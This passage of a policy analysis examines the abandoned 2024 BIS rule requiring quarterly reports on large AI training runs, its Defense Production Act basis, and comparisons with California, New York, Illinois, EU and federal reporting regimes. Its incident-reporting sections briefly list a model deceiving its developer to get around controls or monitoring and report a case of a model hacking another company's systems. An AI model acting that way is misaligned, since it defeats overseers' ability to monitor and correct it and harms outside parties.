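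False alarms would have done little harm if BIS only filed them, but a large number would have made it easier to miss a real warning. A failure to report a real danger is more worrying, because a company that discovers a dangerous ability just before a release has a commercial reason to decide that the result is unimportant or that it had expected something similar. Chaudhry wanted companies to also include these discoveries in the next quarterly report, which would have let BIS review the disclosed ones again but wouldn't have revealed any that companies had left out.

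Several groups therefore wanted BIS to hear from people other than a company's official representatives. IAPS proposed a voluntary channel for staff and third parties, similar to the confidential one Chaudhry wanted for employees. Palisade Research suggested letting employees write anonymously, ideally with protection from retaliation, to the email address BIS had set up for notifications. Under its proposal, companies would have had to confirm that they had told their staff about this option and that non-disclosure agreements wouldn't prevent staff from using it.

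Palisade Research also wanted BIS to interview employees from several teams each quarter, choosing them from a staff roster. BIS could then have questioned people who might never have come forward. But the interviews, like the reports, would have been three months apart, while an employee could have used the email channel on the day of a discovery.

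## Legal authority and the revocation of the executive order

BIS's power to demand reports from companies came from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War so that industry could supply the military. Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to use that power on AI developers but didn't create it, so most of the legal basis for requiring reports remained after President Trump revoked the order.

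### From the statute to BIS

Section 705(a) of the Act lets the President obtain information and require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the Act. This expressly includes information for industry studies that assess "the capabilities of the United States industrial base to support the national defense". Without that language, the power might cover little more than checking whether companies obey the Act's other provisions.

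According to BIS's notice in the Federal Register, Executive Order 13603 delegated this presidential power to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to BIS. President Obama signed that order in 2012, and it is not specific to AI. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 later set out which industry Commerce should question and what it should ask about.

The Act defines "national defense" broadly. BIS quoted the part of the definition that covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". The next sentence, which BIS left out, adds emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration" (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). It would have helped BIS, because a model that finds software vulnerabilities has a more obvious connection to protecting power grids and hospitals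 than to building tanks.

### Whether safety reports count as an industry study

BIS justified the reporting requirement by citing the defense industry's need for reliable and secure AI models. By this reasoning, a developer's test results are information about the industrial base, just as a factory's capacity is. BIS thought the technology was changing fast enough to require "an ongoing assessment" of the industry.

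The statute's wording supports much of this. It mentions both reports and regulations, doesn't limit how often the government may ask, and isn't confined to companies with defense contracts. BIS also cited the Act's finding that the industrial base's international competitiveness affects its ability to support the national defense. However, BIS's earlier industrial studies ended with a final report, while quarterly reporting would have continued as long as a company met the requirements.

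Some of BIS's questions fit the law better than others. Counting the companies able to train large models is plainly a study of industrial capacity. Asking how they protect the weights is also easy to defend, because a manufacturer can't rely on a model that an enemy might alter. Asking for red-team results on biological weapons is harder to justify, since a model's usefulness to a terrorist is not a capability that supports the national defense. BIS answered that the defense industry had to prepare for adversaries who used these models. But an adversary could also use drones or laboratory equipment, so by the same reasoning, the government could demand safety tests from almost any industry with a dangerous product.

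Section 705 requires the President to issue regulations ensuring that officials define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they use the power, and that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. BIS's open-ended topic, "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", fits poorly with the requirement to define scope, though a precise questionnaire could have solved that problem.

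Republicans in Congress objected to the order before BIS proposed its rule. In March 2024, Representative Nancy Mace of South Carolina chaired a House subcommittee hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". The witnesses included Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who had criticised the order for using a law about defense production to oversee a mostly civilian technology that Congress hadn't voted to regulate. Other critics complained that AI was not an emergency, which is a weak argument against the reports because section 705 doesn't require an emergency.

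Critics were only partly right that BIS was regulating AI, because a company could have complied with the proposed rule without changing anything except what it disclosed. But compulsory disclosure can influence behaviour, and someone challenging the rule in court could have quoted the "stringent standards" in BIS's press release to argue that the bureau wanted more than a study.

Two Supreme Court decisions would have helped an opponent challenge BIS's authority to issue the rule. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided in June 2024, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. BIS could have replied that a questionnaire for at most 15 companies does not have that level of significance,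 and that Congress deliberately left room for judgement with the words "in his discretion".

BIS would probably have won a legal challenge to its questions about capacity and security, but would have faced more risk on those about dangerous abilities. No court decided the matter, because BIS never issued a final rule and no company is known to have challenged the January 2024 survey.

An explicit law would have removed the doubt, and it could also have let the government act on what it learned, which section 705 does not. In December 2024, senators including Republican Mitt Romney and Democrat Jack Reed introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most advanced models for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks. Congress didn't pass it.

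The complaint that presidents stretch the idea of national defense extends beyond AI. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow argues that administrations of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. The Trump administration has continued the practice. In October 2026 it used the Act to put $42 million towards a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

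The pipeline money came under the Act's financial support provisions, so it doesn't settle what the government may ask under section 705. Still, officials who treat a gas pipeline as essential to national defense would have trouble arguing that the most advanced AI models are unrelated to it.

### Penalties for not answering

Under section 705(c), anyone who wilfully fails to provide required information faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Officials who disclose confidential answers face the same maximum penalties. Because the failure must be wilful, the penalties apply to a company that knows it has to report and decides not to, but not to one that misjudges whether a run will cross the threshold.

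The $10,000 fine alone would not deter a frontier developer. If a training run at the threshold costs $140 million and lasts 90 days, the fine equals the cost of about nine minutes of training. The risk of prison is more serious, though prosecutors would have to prove that a particular person acted wilfully. The government could also issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it, and a developer that still refused could be held in contempt. A deliberately false answer could break the general federal law against false statements, which carries up to five years in prison.

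### What the revocation removed

BIS did not finish the rule in the 101 days between the close of the comment period on 11 October 2024 and the change of administration. To do so, it would have had to consider and respond to the comments, settle the ambiguities in its draft, and probably send the result to the White House for a review that can take up to 90 days.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order and, in a memorandum, told agencies not to propose or issue any rule until one of his appointees had approved it. BIS therefore could not have issued the final rule without that approval, even if its staff had finished writing it.

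Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to sustain and strengthen the country's global dominance in AI. It required senior White House advisers to review, with the relevant agencies, all actions taken under the revoked order and identify any that conflicted with this policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Both the survey and the proposed rule were actions under the revoked order, but the administration is not known to have announced a decision on either.

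The revocation removed only one link in the legal chain:

| Link | What it did | After 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | Gave the President power to obtain information | Remained law, subject to the Act's expiry dates |
| Executive Order 13603 | Delegated that power to Commerce | Remained in force |
| BIS's general survey regulations | Set procedures and confidentiality rules | Remained in force |
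| Executive Order 14110 | Told Commerce to collect reports on AI | Revoked |
| Proposed rule | Would have required quarterly notifications | Had never been binding |

Trump amended the 2012 order in September 2026, which shows that the delegation was still in use. The amendment let the Interior and Energy departments independently use some of the Act's powers over energy, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

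BIS could therefore still have surveyed AI companies after the revocation. It was no longer instructed to do so, and it could no longer rely on the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model or its provisional thresholds, but it could have written its own definition and thresholds. A company that had ignored the January 2024 survey arguably still had to answer it, because the duty came from section 705 and BIS's regulations. However, any new survey would have had to be consistent with the policy in Executive Order 14179, and BIS had little reason to send one.

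A later president could restore the instruction with a new executive order, without asking Congress for new powers, as long as the Act was still in force.

### The proposal's formal status

The proposed rule's federal tracking number is RIN 0694-AJ55, and the public comments are in docket BIS-2024-0047. BIS is not known to have issued a final rule or a formal notice of withdrawal. The proposal has no legal effect and is best described as abandoned.

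BIS may no longer intend to finish the rule, even though it has not published a withdrawal notice. An agency can leave a proposal untouched for years. It can also drop one from the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of rules in preparation, without publishing a separate notice in the Federal Register. Whether the rule is listed in the Unified Agenda would not change any company's duties.

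Reviving the 2024 proposal would be difficult. BIS wrote that it was proposing the rule to carry out its obligations under section 4.2(a), and those obligations no longer exist. Its arguments about the industrial base could still apply, but its estimate of zero to 15 companies dates from a time when no model was publicly known to have crossed the training threshold. BIS would probably have to publish a new proposal and invite comments again.

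BIS never collected quarterly reports, and it is not known to have repeated the January 2024 survey. BIS wrote in its notice that it "collected information" through that survey, so at least some companies apparently answered. Revoking the executive order did not make their answers public or require BIS to destroy them, because the confidentiality rules come from section 705.

#### The AI Diffusion Rule

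BIS published another AI rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025. It set worldwide licensing requirements for exports of advanced AI chips and the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the reporting proposal. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect without waiting for the agency to consider public comments. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

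BIS had based the Diffusion Rule on export-control law, so revoking Executive Order 14110 did not cancel the rule, and the new administration had to deal with it directly. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. The reporting proposal needed no such announcement because companies had nothing to comply with.

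A final reporting rule would also have outlasted the executive order, at least for a while. Regulations get their legal force from a statute, and an agency normally has to repeal them through a formal process. The new administration could have postponed the rule or declined to enforce it, and Congress could have overturned it by a simple majority in each chamber under a special procedure for recently completed rules. Unless one of these things happened first, developers above the threshold would have had to notify BIS on 15 April 2025.

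### The Act's expiry dates

Congress gives most of the Defense Production Act an expiry date and has repeatedly extended it. Section 705 is among the parts that expire. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950. The most recent dates have come unusually close together:

| Extension | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| Defense authorization act of 2018 | 30 September 2025 |
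| Stopgap law of November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Defense authorization act of December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Stopgap law of September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

Most of the Act's powers lapsed on 30 September 2025, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. The lapse lasted into November. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, identifies only one other lapse in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991.

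If BIS's rule had been in force, the notification due on 15 October 2025 would have fallen within the lapse. The regulations would have required a report, but BIS would have had no current power under section 705 to compel one. A company could have waited for Congress to act, leaving a gap in reporting that was meant to cover the six months ahead.

Section 2004 of the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 extended the Defense Production Act's expiry date from 30 September 2026 to 11 December. The Senate passed the measure by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and Trump signed it on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The extension changed only the expiry date, so section 705 kept its existing wording.

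*December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that Congress had not passed another stopgap by 30 November. Lawmakers were discussing one that would fund the government into February or March. Funding alone would not preserve section 705, because the Act needs its own extension, like the one it got in September. Without one, the power BIS relied on will expire on 11 December 2026, five weeks before what would have been another quarterly deadline.

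The Congressional Research Service (2026) pointed out in February that short extensions give members of Congress more time to consider changes to the Act, while an extension of five or six years requires less legislative work overall. The longer extension is better for a regulator that needs reports every three months.

### What the modernization bill would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would renew the Defense Production Act until 30 September 2031 and rewrite section 705. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced the bill with Joyce Beatty, an Ohio Democrat, and three other members. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. By mid-August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

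In the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), Davidson also proposed adding the text to a larger bill. Neither version is known to have become law by early December.

The bill doesn't mention AI safety reports, but several of its changes would affect them. As introduced, it would make these changes:

| Subject | Current law | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| When the President may demand information | When "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" | When "necessary" |
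| Information for industry studies | Information obtained "in order to" perform them | Information "essential to" perform them |
| Maximum fine for refusing to answer | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Sensitive personal information | No specific ban in section 705 | Government may not use section 705 to obtain it |
| Making regulations | Exempt from the usual federal rulemaking procedure, with a separate 30-day comment requirement | Usual procedure applies |
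| Lawsuits over actions under the Act | No single court for all challenges | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |

The new wording would strengthen the case against BIS's broader questions. BIS can argue under the current law that a question about self-replication is "appropriate" to a study of the AI industry, but under the bill it would have to show that the answer was essential. That would be much harder for a model that no defense company plans to use. Questions about the number of developers, their computing power and their security would probably meet the new standard.

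The ban on sensitive personal information would affect some of the additions that commenters wanted. It covers information whose loss or disclosure could cause a person "substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience, or unfairness". This might include the details of recently departed employees that MIRI requested and the staff roster from which Palisade Research wanted BIS to choose people to interview. Chaudhry's profiles of red-team testers would be less likely to fall under the ban because he asked for them to be anonymous.

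The bill would partly satisfy critics who think the government should use the Act only in an emergency. It would let the government put its orders ahead of others only during declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. It would not add that condition to section 705, so BIS could continue to study industries at other times.

A larger fine would still be small for a frontier developer. By the same calculation as before, $100,000 pays for about an hour and a half of a $140 million training run.

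The bill would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology within the committee that coordinates the Act's use. The subcommittee would study how new technologies affect activities essential to national defense, and would have to consider including AI among those technologies. That would give BIS a stronger basis for studying the AI industry, but the bill gives the subcommittee no power of its own to make AI developers report.

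## Reporting duties in late 2026 and what triggers them

As of December 2026, no known US law requires developers to tell the government about a large training run before it ends. The reporting laws passed by California, New York and Illinois mostly cover existing models and harm that has already occurred. The European Union requires notice of runs still under way, but only for models that developers offer there.

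### California's quarterly summaries

California has the closest surviving equivalent of BIS's schedule. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a "large frontier developer" to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer informs the office in writing of "another reasonable schedule".

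A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in BIS's proposal. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control.

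BIS would have asked companies what they planned to train, while California asks what they have concluded about the dangers of models they already use, for example to write code or run experiments. For the run planned by spring that starts on 1 September and ends on 5 December, BIS would have been told on 15 April. California would usually hear nothing until the company had begun using the model and assessed the risk of doing so, and the summary could follow up to three months after that.

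A summary could occasionally reveal a training run that was still in progress. If a company began using a partly trained model after its training passed 10^26 operations, that version would arguably already be a frontier model. But the company would have to mention the run only if it came up in a risk assessment.

California's duty works better for finished models than BIS's proposal because it doesn't depend on a new training run. A company that spent a year refining one large model would still have to summarise its assessments. On the default schedule, an assessment completed on a random day would reach the state after about 45 days on average, compared with 76 days for a red-team result under BIS's draft. But the state receives only a summary, and SB 53 doesn't provide for a round of follow-up questions like the one BIS planned.

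The duty also covers only assessments that a company has made. SB 53 limits this loophole by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess risks from internal use. How often a company must assess those risks therefore depends largely on what it committed to in its framework.

The compute threshold leaves a larger gap. The summaries don't have to cover models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, because the law doesn't define them as frontier models. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update that definition, and it must consider whether developers can tell before training begins that the law will apply to them.

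Under SB 53, the computing-power total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, whereas BIS left open whether to count that later training.

California's law also applies from the start of training. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, counting the computing power they intend to use. California could have required developers to give notice when training starts, but it didn't.

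The summaries go through a secure portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and are exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 expressly lets the office share incident reports with the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries, so federal agencies may never see them. A large developer that fails to submit a summary faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, a hundred times the maximum fine under BIS's proposal.

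### What counts as an incident

California also requires frontier developers of any size to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

These deadlines are much shorter than a quarter, but California Legislature defined the events narrowly:

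- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

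Only the last of these can occur before anyone is hurt or anything is damaged. The theft of a frontier model's weights wouldn't trigger a report if nobody had yet been injured. A test showing that a model could help build a biological weapon wouldn't trigger one either, though Chaudhry and Palisade Research wanted BIS to hear about such discoveries within days.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Under the law's narrow definition, a model breaking into another company's computers doesn't count unless the model also causes the listed kinds of harm or deceives its own developer.

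Under SB 53, staff responsible for managing critical safety risks can tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, and developers can't stop them or punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and share those concerns with officers and directors at least once a quarter. These provisions resemble the channels that commenters wanted BIS to create, but they protect fewer people than Palisade Research's proposal, which would have covered all staff.

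Newsom has since moved to expand the law. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026). The resulting recommendations, announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), include wider incident reporting and independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. Testing a model during training would at least require an outsider to know about the run, but the announcement doesn't propose that developers notify the state of each run.

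None of this is law yet. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January, and that taking effect sooner requires a two-thirds vote or another special route. California has also passed two laws on AI auditors, but Moses notes that neither requires developers to undergo an audit.

The incident reports could matter more if California broadens them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the state still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It regards SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies. That purpose is close to BIS's, but California will have little evidence if it learns only of rare disasters.

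### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending law, published by the New York State Senate, repealed that version and replaced it with one much closer to California's law.

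New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. Under the official text from the New York State Senate, the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion. As in California, an imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours.

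New York's RAISE Act also requires summaries of internal-use assessments every three months. A developer can request a different schedule, but the state office that administers the law has to agree, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance guidance. In California, the developer can choose any reasonable schedule itself. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

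Another New York provision comes closer to requiring advance notice. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement. They must renew the statement every two years and after certain changes, including a transfer of the model's ownership. The state will therefore learn which companies are developing frontier models there. But a company with a current statement can apparently start another training run without filing again, and a run elsewhere might not count as development in New York.

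The state office could ask for more reporting without a new statute. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) shows that it may consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency, such as information after an incident, safety plans and protocols, and copies of companies' frameworks. A notice before each large training run would go further, and developers might challenge it, but the list isn't exhaustive. Using this provision may be the easiest way to require such notices in the United States.

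According to texts published by the New York State Senate, another state bill would add outside verification to the RAISE Act, and a separate one would require the office to set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks by July 2028.

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the law goes further than the other two by requiring an annual independent audit. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) says the state disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties a year later. An auditor could learn about training runs while checking a company's compliance, but many three-month runs would be over by then.

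In *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), John Bailey defends the three states' general approach, arguing that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The same argument could have supported BIS's proposal, which would also have required disclosure without setting safety standards. The states mostly require disclosure later in a model's life cycle than BIS proposed.

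### The European Union's two-week notice

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission once the model meets the legal test for "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes a model meets this test when its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of BIS's threshold. The notice is due within two weeks after the model meets the test "or it becomes known that it will be met".

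The second trigger brings unfinished runs within the rule. The Act's explanatory recital 112 points out that developers plan large training runs carefully and allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total computation before starting a large pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 operations, the two weeks begin before the chips have performed that many.

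Even the later trigger would usually come early in a frontier run. If the run that starts on 1 September uses 10^26 operations at a constant speed over 95 days, it would pass 10^25 after nine and a half days. A notice would then be due by about 24 September, with 72 days of training left. Grok 3 would have passed 10^25 operations in less than three days.

If a company knows P days before starting a run that it will cross the threshold, and the run lasts L days, the deadline falls before the end of the run when

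P + L > 14.

Under BIS's quarterly schedule, a 30-day training run that began the day the company decided on it had only a 33 per cent chance of overlapping a reporting date. Under Article 52, the notice would be due 14 days after the decision. A four-day run on the largest cluster could still end three days before the notice was due if the company decided on it a week ahead. With ten days of planning, the notice would be due on the last day of training.

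The EU also answers some of the counting questions that BIS left open. Under Recital 111, total training compute includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The small company that adds 10^22 operations to a model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be far below that threshold.

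Article 52 has a weakness much like the one in BIS's draft. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a developer could argue that an unfinished model isn't yet covered and doesn't require notification. The recital and guidelines support the opposite reading, but neither is binding in the way the articles are. The words "will be met" in Article 52 are the stronger counterargument, since they would have little purpose if the duty began only when a model was ready for sale.

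The duty also depends on whether a model is meant for the European market. An American developer that trains a model solely for US customers or a US government agency has no reason to notify EU regulators. Most leading developers sell in Europe, so they can't easily use this exception for their main products, but they could use it for an experimental model.

The notice must show that the model meets the test. The developer doesn't have to repeat it each quarter or include plans for the next six months. Providers of these models must also assess risks and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed in 2025, sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting incidents, depending on the harm. Signatories must report theft of a model's weights within five days, even if nobody has been injured.

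The duty to notify has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The changes to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 did not alter Article 52's deadline.

### Federal access before release

The Trump administration's arrangements center on the release of models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told national security agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough to qualify for review. A developer can give the government access up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

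A test of this kind requires an existing model, so it can't identify a planned training run. Most pre-training would be over by the time the government had access, though post-training might still be going on. By testing the model themselves, officials could learn much more about what it can do than they would have from BIS's written questions.

The framework is formally voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But Lawfare reported that ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, thought the episode might preview how the administration would regulate AI. After seeing this, a developer may decide to talk to officials well before the 30-day period, but nobody outside the government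 can rely on that happening.

The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August without publishing it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The framework could request earlier notice, although none of its publicly known terms do. A voluntary request would not create a duty like the one BIS proposed.

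The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is another set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

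Those are deadlines for setting up oversight, and the commitments reported so far don't include notifying the government of training runs. An auditor with good access might learn of a run while it was under way, but whether the government heard about it would depend on the auditor's terms, which could require confidentiality.

### Bills in Congress

No bill in Congress is known to propose restoring BIS's quarterly notifications. The DPA Modernization Act doesn't tell BIS to survey AI developers.

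The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would impose stronger controls. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and bar companies from deploying such models without taking part. Developers would have to give the department information about training, and even the weights, on request. However, the department would need to know that a model existed before it could ask, and the bill sets no schedule for reporting planned training runs.

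A bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A new federal law could weaken the state duties. California's SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and the Trump administration has sought a single federal law to replace differing state rules. If Congress passed one without its own reporting requirements, the quarterly summaries could end.

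### The duties compared

The 2024 proposal and the EU rule are the only arrangements here designed to reveal individual training runs in advance. The last column assumes that companies report honestly.

| Arrangement | What triggers a report | When it is due | Who receives it | Does it reveal a run before it ends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's 2024 proposal, never in force | A current or planned training run above 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Four fixed dates a year, covering plans for the next six months | BIS | Usually, but it could miss short runs decided on at the last moment |
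| California's SB 53: summaries | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Office of Emergency Services | Only incidentally |
| California's SB 53: incidents | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Only if an incident happens during the run |
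| New York's RAISE Act: summaries, from January 2027 | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another schedule the state office accepts | State office | Only incidentally |
| New York's RAISE Act: incidents, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | State office, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Only if an incident happens during the run |
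| New York's RAISE Act: disclosure statement, from January 2027 | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Beforehand, with renewal every two years and after certain changes | State office | It identifies the developer, but probably not each run |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | A model passes 10^25 training operations, or the provider learns that it will | Within two weeks | European Commission | Yes, if more than two weeks pass between the provider knowing and the run ending |
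| June 2026 executive order | A developer volunteers an unreleased model | Up to 30 days before release | Federal government | Not under its publicly known terms |
| September 2026 accord | No known reporting trigger | Safety teams and auditors by 31 December 2026 | No known recipient of training notices | Not under its publicly known terms |
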